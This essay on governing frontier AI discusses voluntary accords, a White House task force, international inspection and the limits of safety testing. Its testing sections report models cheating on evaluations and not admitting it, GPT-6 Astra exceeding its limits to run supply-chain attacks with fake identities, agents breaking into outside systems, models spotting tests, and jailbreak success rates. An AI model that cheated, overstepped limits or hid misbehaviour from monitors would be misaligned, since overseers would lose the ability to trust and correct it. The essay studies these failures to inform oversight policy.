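The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed that by the end of the year they would announce a process for monitoring their models. Their auditors are due by the same date, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in CNA (2026). An auditor would normally want the standards first. These auditors will have to either help write the standards, and so partly check their own work, or spend their first month with little to audit against. Each company will also set its own minimum, so two companies could pass very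 different audits.

The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January, four months after signing. That is a modest goal, especially for OpenAI, which already had such a committee.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are taking part from outside government.

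Some of these people have histories that could affect their judgement. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders help fund the main campaign for light regulation. Sacks lobbied against Trump's voluntary review of new models. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, so he may have to work with these companies on the accord while deciding whether to sue them. What he learns in one role could help him in the other, but he may hesitate to embarrass a group he helps to lead.

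Under its reported charter, the force is studying the risks that AI poses to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water supplies. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards to the government. Such a law would help outsiders more than anything in the accord. Google took four months to acknowledge that Gemini had entered other companies' systems, and the accord would allow another such delay.

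The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This period, counted from 4 October, ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline, so the force should be able to report whether the six companies kept their first promises. But its charter also covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, which is a lot to address in four months.

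Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. She is right that Trump or a successor could dissolve it at any time. Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through discussion and has mentioned how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both agencies have legal powers the force lacks.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

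The accord follows similar promises from 2023. Joe Biden persuaded seven companies that July, and eight more in September, to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Critics objected at the time that nobody could enforce them. Tech Policy Press's *How to avoid repeating the self regulatory fallacy with AI* called the commitments "nothing more than a handshake agreement" that companies were likely to break.

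In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

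The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. It might also have had good reasons for not describing its security in detail. The study therefore shows that outsiders mostly could not tell whether the companies had kept their word. They would have the same trouble with the accord, because its auditors don't have to report to anyone but the board. Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a way that others can verify.

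A company can also change a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out *AI Safety Levels* that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, but it had not defined level 4 as fully as it had promised. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson said that an October 2024 revision had made the old policy "outdated". Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main list of revisions. It also said that its current policy specified which abilities would require level 4, although it lacked the detailed warning signs of the original plan.

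In February 2026 Anthropic removed a more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A sensible argument for this is that a careful developer that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead. But if every developer reasoned this way, only one with a clear lead would ever consider stopping, and in a close race no developer might have one. Anthropic had dropped the pledge because it depended on one company acting alone, and seven months later Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down together.

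Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Within seven months, three companies had paused or delayed some of their work:

- *OpenAI in August.* After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
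- *Anthropic in August.* It halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- *Meta by September.* Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.
- *OpenAI in September.* After an agent got past internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

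These pauses are evidence that companies can police themselves. Training delays are expensive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, so they had a strong reason to keep going. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product that OpenAI shelved over a problem it had found itself, even though no law required it to.

But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and some were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had little way of checking whether the danger had passed. By September, OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and the public, and it is hard to know how much it would have paused without that pressure, or with a rival about to overtake it.

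Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, thinks that promises of this kind are not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he discusses how to make AI companies decide in the public interest. He and Blair Levin called for one set of enforceable standards for everyone in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024), because otherwise some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. By contrast, an article in City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures while neither party has a plan that voters trust.

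The companies answer that voluntary measures already do some good. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", and its signatories say they will carry it out whether or not the law requires it. Amodei makes a more detailed argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which safety practice persuaded them. He says competitors usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, and that customers and the press can have the same effect.

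There is some evidence that AI companies will copy one another's safety measures. Other developers published their own safety policies after Anthropic did, and Altman promised within hours to copy its embedded evaluators. But a policy is much easier to copy than a pause. Anthropic's pledge to stop development did not lead to a general rule that the company felt it could rely on, and it eventually gave up the pledge.

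Amodei also no longer argues that voluntary action is enough. In November he proposed a law with five main parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. A law would give embedded evaluators the right to stay even after publishing something the company disliked.

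## Does the referee have to be international?

Congress could make Amodei's November proposals binding on American developers, but it has no authority over models trained in China. Like the EU's AI Office, a national regulator can keep a foreign model off its own market. But people elsewhere could still use that model, and it could still attack computers in the country that banned it.

Countries without a frontier developer are in an even weaker position. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. No Australian official had the power to inspect the American company's tests beforehand.

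A check before sale also misses models that nobody sells. The United States could regulate companies' internal research models without a treaty as long as most of the leading developers are American. Military models are much harder to regulate, because no government is likely to let foreigners examine its weapons.

### Altman's forum

Sam Altman suggested an international forum to heads of government at a G7 lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, and wrote about it in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led body of government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set standards, analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology.

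Axios says the forum would certify countries as well as companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Aviation, one of the models Altman cites, shows how that might work. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its earlier rating two years later.

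An AI forum could do something similar. If a country's regulator let the maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, skip the agreed tests, the forum could withdraw the country's certificate. American developers would then stop offering their newest models there, and other members could keep Heron out of their markets.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. The task force cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those that fall short, and banks become wary of dealing with them. A 2021 study from the International Monetary Fund found that being on the milder of the task force's two lists cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

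Access to American AI is probably weaker leverage than access to the world's banks, because a country that loses American AI can switch to Chinese models, some of which anyone can download. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that models from around the world will increasingly approach today's frontier. As those models improve, the world will have more need of common rules, but a country will lose less by ignoring Altman's.

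It is also unclear whether China would be a member. In May, OpenAI backed an American-led body that would include China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Lehane described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together. Democracies might agree on standards sooner by themselves, but those standards would not bind China, America's main competitor.

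In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a much more intrusive body than the 2026 forum, which relies mostly on rewarding countries that comply. They wanted an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would cover any project above a threshold of ability or computing power. It could carry out inspections, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their systems. They also suggested that the world might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year.

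Altman hasn't abandoned the older idea of an international body. He told a summit in India in February 2026 that the world may need something like the IAEA for AI. In June, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development. In his September article, Lehane asks for shared standards on when to slow down or stop, but doesn't say who could order a company to do so.

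The companies would gain from any of these bodies if it spared them from following different rules in every country. Brookings accepts this concern as legitimate, but wants the standards to be enforceable and governments and civil society to help write them. It also wants the standards to cover competition, such as whether smaller developers can get enough computing power. Including competition would make agreement harder, since governments that share a fear of cyberattacks may still disagree about how to treat large companies.

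### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries aren't secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. For a country under full inspection, the process has three stages:

1. *Declaration.* The country tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
2. *Inspection.* Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They also wipe surfaces to pick up particles that would reveal undeclared enrichment.
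3. *Referral.* If the country breaks its obligations, the agency's board of 35 countries can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Much of the inspection comes down to bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 518 kg, then 2 kg is missing. That might be a measurement error. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a gap that large would be an emergency.

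International inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration but did not stop it from getting a bomb. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the board reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

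A copy of this system would be weakest against the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto action against itself. Both are also among the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which don't have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exemption would not cover either country's military models.

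### What could AI inspectors count?

SiliconANGLE says that data centres are much harder to check than aircraft or enrichment plants because outsiders can see so little of what happens inside. That is true of the work the chips do, but the buildings and the chips themselves are fairly easy to count. Heron took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a 90-day training run would need:

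3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 11,500 chips

With servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 16 megawatts, about as much as 13,000 American homes use. Such a site is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also track chips from the factory. The OpenAI founders wrote in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

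But knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for or who is using them. A company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. A data centre training a dangerous model can also look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

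Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested a way round this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of it to see whether the record matched the snapshots. They would need to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips, and developers would have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

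The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a model as good as Heron would need only about 1,400 chips two years later, so an agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more sites.

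Model weights are the hardest part to control. Heron's 400 billion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The IAEA's bookkeeping works because taking uranium from a site reduces the amount left there. A thief who copies Heron's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no stock check would reveal the theft.

| | What inspectors could count | What the count would miss |
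|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Its weight and level of enrichment | Material at secret sites |
| AI chips | Chips leaving the factory and arriving at data centres | Smuggled chips, and who is using the declared ones |
| Data centres | Buildings, electricity and cooling | Whether the chips are training a model or running one |
| Model weights | Copies that a developer declares | Any other copy |

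International inspection therefore looks more feasible for large training runs than for finished models. Inspectors would have to act early, because counting chips would do little to control a model whose weights had already spread.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are trying something much more modest. After talks between officials, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical accounts of the agreement. The American account calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but Beijing kept using "AI" while saying it respected the American wording.

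Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government. Washington could have called quickly to explain that it was an accident. But OpenAI's staff reportedly didn't realise what their models had done until Hugging Face went public, so Washington would have had nothing to report.

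Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would be a sensible place to start, though it would leave out near misses like most of the break-ins of 2026.

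Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

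Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised closer co-operation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak word, because it includes an officer who spends five seconds approving a target that a computer has chosen. Neither country could easily check what happened in the other's command centres, either.

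Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have gone about as far as US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The dispute over chips makes inspections even less likely. A register of every advanced chip would help verify a treaty, but it would also help the United States enforce its export controls, so China has good reason to refuse the register.

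### China's own organisation, the United Nations and America's allies

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a Chinese-led body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and promised to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. The proposal emphasizes access more than inspection. It would compete directly with Altman's offer, because a government that found American standards too strict could turn to China's organization instead.

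The United Nations has the widest membership but little power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence on non-military AI but does not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments. A White House adviser had already told the UN that the United States would "totally reject" attempts at centralised global control of AI. The Trump administration therefore seems unlikely to accept foreign inspectors, though it might accept a forum that it led.

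America's allies have their own reasons to be wary of such a forum. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations mention Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo when expressing doubts about an industry-funded American standards body. Days before Altman spoke in Évian, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models, including users in allied countries. At the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron criticised such unilateral restrictions, according to Goargula AI News (2026), which summarises an Associated Press report. Semafor reports that Lehane presented common standards as a way to secure continued access to frontier models. Such standards would be valuable only if Washington agreed to be bound by them too.

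Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The board coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries but leaves each government to put them into law. A forum like this would be easier for allies to accept than an American certifier, but it could do little about a member that ignored it.

The allies do have some bargaining power. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Any system that tracked chips from the factory would need the help of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, so those governments could ask for a vote on the standards in return.

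## Can anyone test whether a model is safe enough?

Any AI referee, national or international, would have to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Testers have become fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it can't or won't, which a referee needs to know before approving a release.

### How a score becomes a verdict

A *dangerous-capability test* gives a model a harmful task in a controlled setting and measures how often it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks for a model to break into. GPT-5.5 completed one 32-step range in two of ten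 attempts. Tests for biological weapons are less direct. Testers use written questions and harmless laboratory work, because it would be irresponsible to let a beginner make a real pathogen with a model's help.

Neither of GPT-5.5's scores settles whether it was safe to release. Even two successes out of ten can matter, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much ability is too much. For example, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability covers a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI defines this threshold in words instead of as a score, so its staff have to judge which test results meet it.

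If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, scores far below such a threshold, its maker can argue that it is too weak to do serious damage. AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments in 2024. Once a model passes the threshold, its maker has to show instead that the safeguards work and that the model won't misbehave on its own, both of which are harder to test.

OpenAI is already in this position with GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as Critical in September. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

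1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for suspicious use, so the true figure could be very different. But an attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of succeeding even when the refusal rate sounds high.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI had deliberately built a way into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as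 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

A referee should be wary of treating a low score as proof that a model is harmless, since even the people who built the range were so wrong about the next few months. A model may also fail because the tester gave it the wrong tools or too little computing power. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears to be. It describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

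One set of tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. But during the same tests, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

Showing that a model can do harm is easier than showing that it can't, because one genuine success is enough. Testers still have to check that the success was genuine. A mistake in the set-up of AISI's Zero Energy cyber range let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features as well as the models' own safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought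 it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### The arithmetic of clean runs

Suppose a tester gives Heron a series of tasks and counts a failure whenever it does something dangerous. If the chance of failure on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

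(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, Heron could still fail as often as once in 100. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that rate, Heron would fail 100 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day.

Developers can run short tasks on this scale. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Long tasks are harder to run this many times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security reports. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 53 years if run one after another, or 19 days on 1,000 copies of the range. A large developer could afford this, and it would fit within the 30 days that Hassabis proposes for a review, but it would cover only one kind of attack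 by one version of the model.

The formula also depends on assumptions that often fail for AI. One is that runs are independent, which isn't true if they repeat the same few situations. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models break the rules to get a better score in 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Even thousands of runs without a violation in those scenarios would reveal little about how a model would behave in a very different one.

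The test tasks must also resemble real use. Attackers search for the one prompt that works, and once somebody finds it, a failure rate of one in 10,000 could become one in two for everyone who copies it. The developer might also update the model or connect it to new tools after the test. Models can recognise some tests and may behave differently when they do. Running more tests can't correct for this, because the model may recognise those too.

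### When a model cheats

METR, the research non-profit that now has staff inside Anthropic, ran into a different problem in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. A model with an 11-hour horizon is expected to complete half the tasks that would take a person 11 hours, however long the model itself takes.

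GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
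| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and none is obviously the right choice. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have managed the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. But finding a way round a test also takes skill, and that skill is relevant to concerns about loss of control.

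METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. That was a reasonable way to fill the gap, but the scores came from OpenAI, the company under review, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

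Other companies' models cheat too. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so might notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide it. By this reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% result in Gray Swan's scenarios could mean that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. To tell which, a referee would need to know how OpenAI had trained the model and how well OpenAI's monitoring worked.

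### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it a simulated security exercise with limits on what it was allowed to attack. In 29.2% of runs, the model ignored the limits and completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra used fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, but Astra still carried out some attacks.

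AISI measured these percentages with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, so they don't show the chance of an attack in ordinary use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, a situation that may be rare in everyday work. The figures also mix willingness with skill, because Astra may have completed attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol started but couldn't finish.

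AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. That could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better if it suspects someone is watching, or worse if it thinks the victims aren't real.

GPT-5.5's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If AISI gave it 50 runs, for instance, the upper bound on its rate from the formula above would be 6%, about the rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

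OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. AISI's results seem to contradict this, but both could be right. OpenAI's simulation used thousands of its own coding tasks, while AISI looked for one kind of failure that had already happened elsewhere. A model can improve on average and still get worse in the rare situations that cause harm, so a referee needs both kinds of test. AISI says that past incidents are a good guide to what to test for, but that nobody yet has a reliable way to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

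### Release checks and continuous oversight

Even perfect tests at release would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during the company's internal testing. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes with more access to sensitive systems.

Anthropic's proposed risk reports would cover some of these internal models, but six months between reports is a long time in this industry. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to become more frequent if progress speeds up.

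Continuous oversight would need much more access than testers usually get. For its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR could use the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the working notes the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about some internal incidents. But METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's new arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to that level of access. AISI has begun attacking companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses.

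Staff would be the next constraint. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the July attack at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. Overseers would therefore have to rely on software to pick out suspicious activity, and then test that software too. They would also have to work quickly, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A reviewer who read the logs once a day could easily discover an attack only after it was over.

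Repeating every long test on every version of a model would use a great deal of computing power. An overseer could instead run short tests often and long ones only when a short test showed a change. AISI has released a tool that helps by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Testing dangerous models is also risky, even for a government. In August, AISI reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a comparison of two cyber ranges. This happened in a few of the comparison's 122 runs, which involved seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most testing around the start of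 October.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during that pause. If the launch had needed approval based on AISI's riskiest tests, Britain would have had to delay it or decide without those tests. Safer tests can also be less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, though most attackers would have an internet connection.

A continuous overseer would hold more secrets and interfere more in a company's research than a body that examined finished models. A check at release is still useful, because release suddenly increases the number of people who could misuse a model, but it can't replace oversight of what happens before then.

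### What imperfect tests still catch

An imperfect test can still reduce risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 30 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. Of the 875 that passed, 20 would be dangerous, so the chance that an approved model was dangerous would fall from 5% to 2.3%. The test would stop more than three safe models for every dangerous one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a failed test leads to a few weeks of further checks, but much less so if it leads to a permanent ban.

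Outside testers have already found dangerous flaws in AI products. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after its release.

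Tests can also help people who have no say over releases. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix software flaws within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because they have trailed the best closed models by four to six months. The test gave defenders some time to prepare.

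## Do the arguments for and against government oversight hold?

Imperfect tests can still reduce risk, but that doesn't settle whether governments should be the ones to act on the results. Company heads and officials disagree about this, and nearly all of them would gain if their side won.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Dario Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, but agrees with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. Amodei's interest in the outcome doesn't make his argument wrong.

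A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check whether a race rewards carelessness, but outsiders can't easily check Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer. That claim also makes Anthropic look impressive to investors, so it calls for caution. The same caution applies to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who now chairs Trump's science advisory council, when he plays down the need for rules that might slow the industry.

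### Competition punishes the careful company

Amodei argues that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom", in which each company takes risks because its rivals do. In a simple example, the maker of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, has one rival. Each company can finish its safety tests or cut them short and launch sooner. The table shows invented profits in millions of dollars, with Heron's maker first.

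| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker is careful | 100, 100 | 40, 140 |
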